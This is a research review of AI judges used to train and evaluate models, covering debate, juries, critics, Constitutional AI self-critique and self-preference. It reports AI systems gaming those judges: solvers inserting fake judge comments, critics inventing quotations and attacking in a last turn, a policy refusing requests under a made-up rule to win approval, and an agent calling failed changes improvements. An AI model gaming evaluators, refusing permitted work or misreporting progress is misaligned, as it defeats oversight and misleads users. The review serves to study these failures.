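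In all of these experiments with assigned answers, one debater had the right answer, but a policy in training often doesn't have one. Elasky and Nakasako tested debates about code in which both sides had proposed wrong solutions. The AI judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time, compared with 62% under consultancy, so adding an opponent increased the belief shift it was supposed to cancel. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when a judge sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right. A test set for debate should therefore include questions where neither side is right, and let the judge reject both.

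### Juries and shared errors

A judge who makes occasional random mistakes is not much use to a dishonest debater, who cannot predict them. An error that the judge makes every time is different, because a debater can steer the argument towards it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to finding a bug in the judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that such systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury of diverse judges might reduce the risk, as Carro and colleagues summarise their argument. (Judge hacking means raising the score by exploiting the judge's errors, without improving the output.)

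A panel of judges is harder for a dishonest debater to exploit if the judges make different errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is right about 90% of small claims and always wrong about the other 10%, and that the debater can choose which of an argument's 20 steps to dispute. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one step is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Adding identical judges does not change this, because they are all wrong about the same steps. With three judges whose errors are unrelated, a majority is wrong about only 2.8% of claims, and the chance that the debater has a step to exploit falls to 43%. With seven such judges, it falls to 5%.

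Real judges' judgments are partly correlated. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three and counted their votes afterwards. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Individuals in the three experiments that supplied the jurors were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority was only about four points better.

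Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person discussed the debate with two AI judges, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues built two kinds of AI jury. In the uniform juries, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse juries mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic description. Each jury had some judges with true beliefs and some with false ones, and one group outnumbered the other by one.

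The results for uniform panels fit the prediction of Voudouris and colleagues. When the majority held the false belief, a vote among three judges was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. Seven judges did only slightly better, at 17% before and 21% after. But the researchers had put the shared error into the judges' instructions, so a majority vote was almost bound to repeat it. The result is therefore little evidence of how often separate judges share errors that they weren't given.

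The comparison after discussion is more informative. In panels of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of diverse judges from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), while the accuracy of uniform judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference between those changes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The diverse panels had both a mix of models and demographic descriptions, so either could explain the difference. The calculation above concerns voting in diverse AI panels, which Carro and colleagues did not test.

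Requiring three uniform judges to reach consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring rule, which counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. But judges in the minority also yielded far more often than judges in the majority (54% versus 5%).

Wrong positions may even have had an advantage in uniform panels. In panels of three without a consensus rule, judges alone in holding the true belief gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, while judges alone in holding the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. If this held generally, it would count against the premise that lies are easier to refute than to sustain. But the evidence is weak, because the difference in panels of three is not significant after correction for multiple tests, and judges may have held the false belief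 more firmly. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Their contrast with uniform panels was clear in panels of seven, where judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued for statements that the researchers had assigned, so none of these panels faced a debater looking for its weak points. The results therefore describe average performance, while Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst case. To test the worst case, an auditor would first measure how often jurors are wrong about the same claims, then let the debater choose which claims to dispute.

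## Critics, and training against an AI judge

A critic has a simpler job than a debater because it only has to find fault with one answer. Its critique can undo a misleading shift in the judge's beliefs or cause a new one.

Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right, and the critic always objects strongly enough to lower the log-odds by 1. The judge's estimate falls to 46%, so it rejects the answer whether or not the answer is right. A critic like this makes the judge stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge gets better at that only if critiques of wrong answers are more convincing than critiques of right ones.

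### Critics that help people

Early work at OpenAI tested whether critics help people notice errors. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People found about 50% more flaws with the models' help, and the gain was similar for flaws that other people had planted to make summaries misleading. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), and much of that code contained bugs that contractors had inserted. The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

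Both results are counts of the flaws found, so they don't show how often a critique makes someone reject a right answer, or whether help from a model leads to better verdicts. Modulo Research tested this in *Confirmation bias*, where 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received guidelines from GPT-4 on what to look up when checking its answer.

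People with the guidelines were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, not a significant difference. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have been right 75% of the time. When the answer was wrong, people still became more confident in it after their research, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which suggests that a failed search for errors can strengthen a shift toward a wrong answer.

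The guidelines offered weaker help than a critique because they suggested questions to research instead of pointing out an error. For the questions GPT-4 answered incorrectly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

### When an AI judge reads a critique

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics with AI judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution. The same model, acting as critic, then decided whether the solution was right and explained why. Unlike a debater with an assigned side, the critic could agree with the solution. The solver and critic exchanged rebuttals, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The comparison was a form of consultancy in which the solver defended its own solution.

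Each judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong". The F1 score for a verdict is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the verdict is correct when the judge gives it) and recall (the share of solutions deserving the verdict that receive it).

Critics raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings, although a simpler judge prompt cut one of these gains to 7 points. The other two pairings showed no detectable change. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and found gains in five of eight pairings.

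Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, acceptance of wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, apparently as a share of all verdicts, while rejection of right solutions stayed about the same. For one pairing, in which Qwen3.5-35B judged programs written by Qwen3.5-122B, the published figures are detailed enough to calculate the same rates used earlier for other judges.

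| Condition | Wrong solutions rejected (CRR) | Right solutions rejected (IRR) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver defends its solution | 38% | 5% | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Solver and critic | 67% | 5% | 2.1 | −0.6 |

*Calculated from the macro-F1 scores, acceptance rates and solver accuracy that Elasky and colleagues report.*

The critic made this judge stricter and better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. The supportive explanations in the JUPE benchmark changed leniency but left this ability about the same.

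Rebuttals added little. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. A stronger judge gained less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, macro-F1 without a critic rose from 69% to 81%, while the score with a critic stayed at about 83%. A developer who can use a stronger judge may therefore get much of the benefit without a critic.

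### Checking the critic or copying it

The judges did much worse when the critic was wrong.

| Critic and judge | Judge's recall, critic right | Judge's recall, critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

*From the update by Elasky and colleagues.*

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though they were prompted to check the solution themselves. Other results support this. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

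The evidence points to partial deference rather than rubber stamping. A judge that always copied the critic would have zero recall when the critic was wrong, but these judges had a recall of about one half. In the successful pairings, judges had checked the solution in most of their correct verdicts. Questions that fool the critic are also likely to be harder, so a judge would do worse on them even without reading the critique. An auditor can measure the deference by showing the judge the same solutions without the critique and counting how many correct verdicts a wrong critique reverses.

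The critic's accuracy matters a lot even if the judge only partly defers to it. Before using a critic, an auditor should test whether it classifies answers better than the judge does alone. In the two pairings without gains, the critic was no more accurate than the judge alone.

### The dispute over macro-F1

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the choice of macro-F1, because it gives higher scores to judges that return both verdicts about equally often. Suppose half of all solutions are right and a judge guesses at random. Its accuracy is 50% however many it accepts, but its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. Judges accept more when nobody criticises the solutions, so debate could score higher on this measure without helping judges tell right solutions from wrong ones.

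Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite problem when most solutions are right. In one condition without a critic, the judge accepted every solution, which gave it 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They also calculated the macro-F1 of random judges with the acceptance rates observed in the Qwen programming pairing. The result was 0.498 for the debate condition and 0.487 for the other condition, a one-point difference that is far too small to explain the 14-point gain.

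They then checked the results with Youden's J, the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J equals CRR minus IRR, and is zero for any judge that guesses. Debate raised J significantly in all five successful pairings, and accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

The reply answers the objection about guessing, but J can also rise when a judge with some skill moves its cut-off closer to the middle. The rise in d' calculated above shows that such a shift can't fully explain the result for the Qwen pairing. The same objector also complained that a critic who may agree with the solver is not a debate opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial, and they have not tested how well it works when the models train against the judge.

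### Training with and without a critic

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran that kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, on problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

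In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided, and the same model learned to be both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. In both versions, the researchers used the reference answers only to measure results. As a ceiling, a third run trained the solver directly on those answers.

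To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. Write TP for right answers accepted, FN for right answers rejected, TN for wrong answers rejected and FP for wrong answers accepted. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is (63 × 20 − 10 × 7) / √(73 × 70 × 30 × 27), or 0.58. Later in training, 70 solutions are still right, but the judge accepts 68 of them and rejects only 5 of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 73% to 93%, which looks like progress in the reward, but the MCC has fallen to 0.25.

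In the baseline, reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher: 0.7474, compared with 0.7263 for the baseline and 0.7730 for training on the reference answers. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

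(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is less certain than it looks, because it is one small difference divided by another. At the lower end of debate's confidence interval, 0.7369, the share recovered would be 23%. The ceiling also comes from a single run. The researchers put more weight on the stability, because a developer without reference answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

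Slower training may account for some of that stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. That would not obviously explain the higher peak. It also would not explain why, with a deliberately weakened judge, letting the solver answer the critique kept the MCC more stable than critique alone. (Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they tested finished models.)

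Simpler changes to the baseline made hacking worse. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than having it score solutions one at a time. Asking the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster.

The solver also easily applied what it had learned about the judge to new problems. The gap in reward between training problems and unseen ones was much smaller with an AI judge than with reference answers. The researchers suggest that a judge may make the same errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, the policy could learn a trick from a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

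### Why the critiques had to be short

Debate worked in these experiments only when the critic had a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer texts. The team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

A critic that always persuades the judge to reject the solution destroys the information in the reward. If the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the solver gains a lot by being right. If the critic gets nearly everything rejected, right and wrong solutions both earn close to zero, and any remaining differences in reward may have little to do with correctness.

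The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. Results were similar, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

The limit reduces hacking but doesn't make the critic honest. In most runs, the critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. But it received more reward whenever the judge rejected the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, quibbled over the wording of problems, and used bold text and capitals to demand a rejection. Against the weakened judge, it often made up quotations from the solution.

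The DeepMind team accepts some dishonesty from the critic because only the solver's first response is kept after training. In their view, false critiques do no harm as long as they push the solver towards right answers. The 150-word limit on critiques is harder to defend, because a subtle error in a long proof may take more words to explain. On such problems, a short critique could leave the judge misled, and training would then fail to penalize subtle errors.

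A further experiment suggests that the judge was also part of the problem. When the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. The model could therefore recognise wrong solutions better than it could persuade the judge that they were wrong.

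### When the critic exploits the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and critic in a similar way, with less reassuring results. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first and then call the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

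*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference mainly to the task. Wells and colleagues used an easier dataset, and their model could already solve most of the problems and criticise solutions well. The DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, so both roles still had something useful to learn.

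This explanation is plausible, because a critic with few real errors to find can win only by inventing them. But DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge on hard problems when its critiques had no word limit. Critiques in Wells and colleagues' experiment could be several times longer than 150 words, so length may explain as much of the difference as the task does. Neither team has run the other's problems under its own rules, which would test this.

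It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions to each question and keeping those the judge scored highest. On programming questions, stronger selection raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but choosing the critiques that best persuaded the judge made almost no further difference. However, the DeepMind team found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic.

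The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment mostly chose among ten samples on 28 questions. A fixed critic may be good enough for selection this weak, but a long training run gives the solver time to learn what the critic misses.

### Would a better judge be enough?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems without a critic, using judges of different sizes. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy stayed at 61% accuracy on new problems while its 7-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate rose from 66% to 78%. The same training with rewards based on the true answers raised accuracy by about 5 points, so the policy was capable of improving. One accepted solution correctly listed the numbers of pictures three people had drawn as 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

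Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that were initially better at ranking right answers above wrong ones were fooled less badly (a correlation of −0.69). The judge's lead over the policy was a less reliable predictor. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, yet it was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to tell which factor matters more, and almost all of these judges were at least as large as the policy, unlike the weak judges that concerned DeepMind.

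Reasoning before scoring can also make a judge harder to fool, but it brings a new danger. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small judges and had a stronger AI model score the results. When the small judges did not reason, the scores they gave climbed to the maximum while the stronger model's scores eventually fell, which revealed the hacking. When the small judges did reason, the stronger model's scores rose as well.

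One policy trained in this way learned to fool both judges by refusing the user's request, inventing a rule that forbade it, and adding a note praising the refusal. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not involved in the training, and beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. The small reasoning judges had learned from the stronger model's reasoning, which may be why they shared its weakness. Agreement between AI judges therefore cannot replace independently checked answers.

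### Signs to watch during training

The clearest warning sign of hacking is a reward that rises while the judge's MCC falls. The auditor can measure the MCC on held-out prompts with checked answers, which an audit of RLHF also needs. The auditor can also detect hacking by reading the solutions and the judge's evaluations.

The MCC can fall for different reasons, so the auditor should also plot the rates at which the judge rejects right and wrong answers. If the judge is rejecting a smaller share of wrong answers, the solver is getting more of them accepted. If it is rejecting a larger share of right answers, the critic is probably exploiting it, and the solver's reward may be falling at the same time. The MCC can also fall simply because the policy has improved and more of its answers are right. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects two thirds of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.58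 when 70% of answers are right, but only 0.37 when 95% are.

The other warning sign is that one player wins nearly every round, which an auditor can see without reference answers. A critic that wins almost every time may be facing a weak solver or hacking the judge, and in both cases the solver learns little from the reward about which solutions are better. Tightening the word limit is then a reasonable first test. Even when the win rate is balanced, both players may be getting better at fooling the judge at the same pace. DeepMind's researchers also had solvers play against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, which showed when each side had stopped improving against the other.

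## Constitutional self-evaluation

In Constitutional AI, the model that wrote a response also criticises it, and nobody argues the other side. The written principle stays fixed, but the judge relies on its beliefs about the facts to apply it, and the response can change those beliefs.

### The procedure, step by step

Bai and colleagues start with a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the same model to identify ways this response is harmful or illegal, and to rewrite it. The rewritten response advises against hacking. They repeat the critique and revision four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random, and train a fresh copy of a pretrained model on the revisions.

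The newly trained model then writes two responses to each prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a principle for comparing them, such as which is less harmful. The probabilities it gives to the two responses become a training label. The preference model that supplies the reward learns from about 183,000 of these labels and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.

| Step | Judge | What it reads |
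|---|---|---|
| Critique | The helpful model | Its own response |
| Revision | The helpful model | Its own response and its own critique |
| Comparison | Usually a pretrained model | Two responses by a relative, trained on the helpful model's revisions |
| Comparison with written reasoning | The helpful model | Two responses by a model trained on its own revisions |

*Where the judge reads its own text or a close relative's, from the procedure of Bai and colleagues.*

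When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its reasoning usually stated which response was better, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained models less extreme. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% label implies a reward difference of about 0.41, and a 99% label a difference of about 4.6. The limit therefore weakens the effect of a mistaken verdict, but training still favours the wrong response.

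The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still less harmful than the original responses, and large models revised about as well without writing a critique. Faulty critiques therefore seem not to have made the revisions much worse on these prompts. But a judge needs no specialist knowledge to see that breaking into a neighbour's wifi is wrong. Legal or medical advice is harder to judge, because its harm depends on facts the judge may not know.

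### Bad advice under a good principle

Suppose a tenant is moving out and fears that the landlord will keep the deposit. Local law forbids tenants from using the deposit to cover the last month's rent, and the landlord can sue for unpaid rent. In one response, the AI confidently says that the law lets tenants skip the last month's rent and use the deposit to cover it. In another, it advises paying the rent and claiming the deposit afterwards. Under the principle, the judge should choose the response less likely to harm the tenant.

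Give the cautious advice a value of 0. Skipping the rent is worth 1 if it is lawful and −4 if it is not. A judge who thinks it is lawful with probability q values that advice at

q − 4(1 − q) = 5q − 4,

and so prefers it only if q is above 80%. If the judge starts at 30%, the value is −2.5. If the confident response raises q to 90%, the value is 0.5 and the judge chooses the wrong advice. The response's claim has become a premise of the evaluation. A critique written at this point might even call the cautious advice harmful, because it makes the tenant pay money that the law supposedly lets them keep.

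The response can also change how serious the judge considers a harm. If it describes the matter as a small dispute about money in which nobody is in danger, the judge may score a lawsuit as −1 instead of −4. The advice is then worth 2q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above 50%. A judge that is 60% sure that skipping the rent is lawful would value the advice at −1.0 if a lawsuit counts as −4, and at 0.2 if it counts as −1. The response has changed V, the value the judge gives to an outcome, without changing q or the judge's beliefs about tenancy law.

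Shared training causes a different problem, because the judge and the writer may both have learned the false rule from the same web pages. A judge that is already 90% sure of the rule prefers the wrong advice before reading any argument, so comparing its verdicts with and without the argument would show no shift. An auditor can detect the false belief by asking the judge the legal question without showing it a response.

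### When a judge ignores what it knows

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a judge can adopt a response's claims even when it has the knowledge to reject them. The experiments used school mathematics and no written principles. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning.

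As a judge, the same model could solve most of these problems itself, but it usually relied on the proposed answer instead. It solved 93% of them when it did not see a proposed answer, so if it had solved each problem independently and accepted only matching answers, it would have accepted at most 7% of the wrong ones. When it was told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the proposed answer.

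Part of this improvement may come from extra reasoning. In a replication with another model, the judge that solved problems independently could use up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored a proposed answer could use only 256. Answering first made a weaker judge slightly worse on programming problems, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Tenancy advice also rarely has a single answer that a judge can match exactly.

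Zhou replaced the self-judge with a panel of judges from three model families and accepted an answer only if all three approved it. After training, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

### How much room a principle leaves

AI judges interpret the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five judges on 56 rules. All five tended to read the rules broadly, but how strongly varied by model and rule. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), judges assessed customer-support conversations, including 36 in which a client mentioned an exception only indirectly. In those 36, the share of verdicts that followed the rule's literal wording ranged from 43% to 92% across models.

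Rewording a rule can change a judge's verdict even when the rule's meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept an AI agent's behaviour fixed and rephrased the safety policy. Up to 9.1% of verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was repeated. Judges can also respond too little to changes in a rule's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a scoring criterion and kept the response the same. The judge reversed its verdict, as it should have, in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

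These experiments changed the rule or the judge but not the response. They make it plausible that a response could influence how a judge reads a vague principle, but they don't show it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises Constitutional AI for leaving its principles vague and proposes adding a set of human decisions in particular cases. One such decision could establish that a lawsuit over rent counts as serious harm under the tenancy principle. That would make the looser reading harder to justify, but would not correct a judge's false belief about the law.

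### Self-preference

A judge with self-preference favours responses written by itself or related models because of which model wrote them. Unlike a belief shift, this bias exists before the judge reads the response. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did.

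Precise criteria do not remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used coding tests whose results a program can verify. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. These errors were a small share of its verdicts, which were 97% accurate overall. The ratio may also reflect shared errors more than favouritism, because a model can overlook a bug for the same reason it wrote it.

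In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-preference from trouble judging hard questions. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge preferred its own more strongly. About half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance under this test. Many judges had struggled with hard questions, whoever wrote the answers.

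Telling a judge that it produced something can raise the score it gives. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose story elements from a shared list, so that writing style could not reveal the author. With authors hidden, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges whose scores varied little. On every criterion, at least 81% of these two judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores. Labelling a selection "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

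The critique step of Constitutional AI in effect tells the model that it wrote the response it is judging, because it asks about "the assistant's last response" in a conversation where the model is the assistant. This could make critiques too lenient. Leniency is less of a problem in the comparison step, because the same model wrote both responses and a preference for that model's work favors neither. A false legal claim in one of the responses can still decide the comparison.

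### Judges with firm beliefs

A judge can also reward arguments for agreeing with what it learned in training. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Findings of ACL 2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. One model gave a 1 to the bare claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and a 6 to the bare claim that it cannot. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither sentence contains an argument. None of four prompts, including one that told models to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement, removed the bias on harmful claims and misinformation.

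In these examples the favoured claim is true, so the models might just have been rewarding truth. To rule this out, the researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating of the sentence "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most striking cases, and ratings changed by about 1 to 1.7 points on average. Still, the results show that training can instil a belief that biases the model's judgement, whether or not the belief is true.

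Such a judge is hard to talk out of its beliefs, whether they are right or wrong. In the debate example, an argument moved a judge from 50% to 82% confidence. The same argument would leave a judge who was 99% sure of the opposite still 96% sure of it. This may be why explanations swayed AI judges so easily on hard questions about images, where the judges had little firm knowledge.

Zahraei and colleagues also gave models an authoritative document that supported a claim contradicting their training. When the claim was misinformation, Gemma-2-9b followed its own belief over the document 90% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 39% and OLMo-3-7B 19%. Ignoring a document that supports misinformation usually leads to the right verdict, but a judge that is sure tenants may skip the last month's rent might ignore the text of the law in the same way. Asking for explicit reasoning does not reliably help, since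 it increased the bias in 40% of conditions across fact-checking, essay scoring and debate judging.

### When the judge checks its own judging

Some developers use self-evaluation to train the judge itself. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system in which a judge reads a response and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning, and answers YES or NO for each criterion. A copy of the same model, the checker, then scores that reasoning against a second set of criteria. This score is the judge's only reward, and the researchers update the checker to match the judge after every training step.

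At first, the checker also answered YES or NO, and the reward was the share of its answers that were YES. In a version tried next, the checker gave one overall score from 0 to 4.

| Checker's answer format | Reward | Judge's accuracy | Judge's share of YES answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO, like the judge | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.730 → 0.791 |
| One score from 0 to 4 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 | 0.707 → 0.695 |

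*Changes during training of a 9-billion-parameter model, from Liu and colleagues.*

With the shared format, training that made the judge say YES more often also made its copy say YES more often, and the copy then gave more reward. This was closer to a lower threshold for saying YES than to a change in belief, since the copy didn't have to be persuaded of anything false. In the second version, saying YES more often no longer directly raised the score, and reward and accuracy rose together. The new format also replaced several separate checks with one overall assessment, which may account for some of the gain.

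Even with separate formats, prolonged self-training eventually lowered overall accuracy. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, accuracy on the full set of criteria fell from 95.3% to 89.7%, below its starting level, although accuracy on a small set of difficult criteria rose from 73.7% to 75.9%. The researchers used 100 prompts with human-verified labels to decide when to stop, so the method still depends on some outside evidence. They also argue that a checker that learns along with the judge is better than an external one, but a larger external checker did better on two of the four benchmarks in that comparison and worse on the other two.

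### Agents that grade their own progress

An agent that works for long periods often has to decide whether its last change helped. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a July 2026 pilot study, Park and Choi had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups, which they measured with a hidden simulator of users. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them.

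Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, with three runs of six cycles each. When the agent's own claim was enough to keep a change, every change went through, and sign-ups fell from an average peak of 95 to 77 by the end. When a stronger model read the complete files and was told to be critical, sign-ups ended at 87. But 4 of the 9 changes it accepted had reduced sign-ups, including a cleaner-looking page that lost 23, and it rejected 3 of the 8 changes that had increased them. When the simulator's measurements decided, the final average was 113.

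The last method could not make a mistake, because the simulator also defined success. Three runs are also too few to establish the size of the differences. A second task is more informative because the website had to meet five requirements that anyone could check from its files, such as having an email field. The critical judge made no errors on this task.

Self-evaluation may work well for a principle against insults, because a judge can usually see from the text whether a response is insulting. It may be less reliable for a principle against harm. Whether advice about a deposit harms a tenant, for example, depends on the law and on what the landlord does next. The judge would still lack this information if the principle were stricter or the critique more careful.

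### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have kept a constitutional principle fixed and changed only how a response justifies itself, but some studies come close. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) left a web agent's actions unchanged, rewrote only its stated reasoning, and found that judges accepted many more failed tasks as successful. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 AI judges of safety and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%.

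An auditor could run the missing test with questions on a topic such as local housing law, using answers an expert has checked. For each question, the auditor writes one right and one wrong piece of advice, then prepares four versions of each piece: alone, with a factual justification, with a sentence about what counts as harm, and with neutral text of the same length. The judge compares the right and wrong advice under a principle whose wording never changes. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) contains a suitable prompt, which allows ties and tells the judge not to reward length or fluency.

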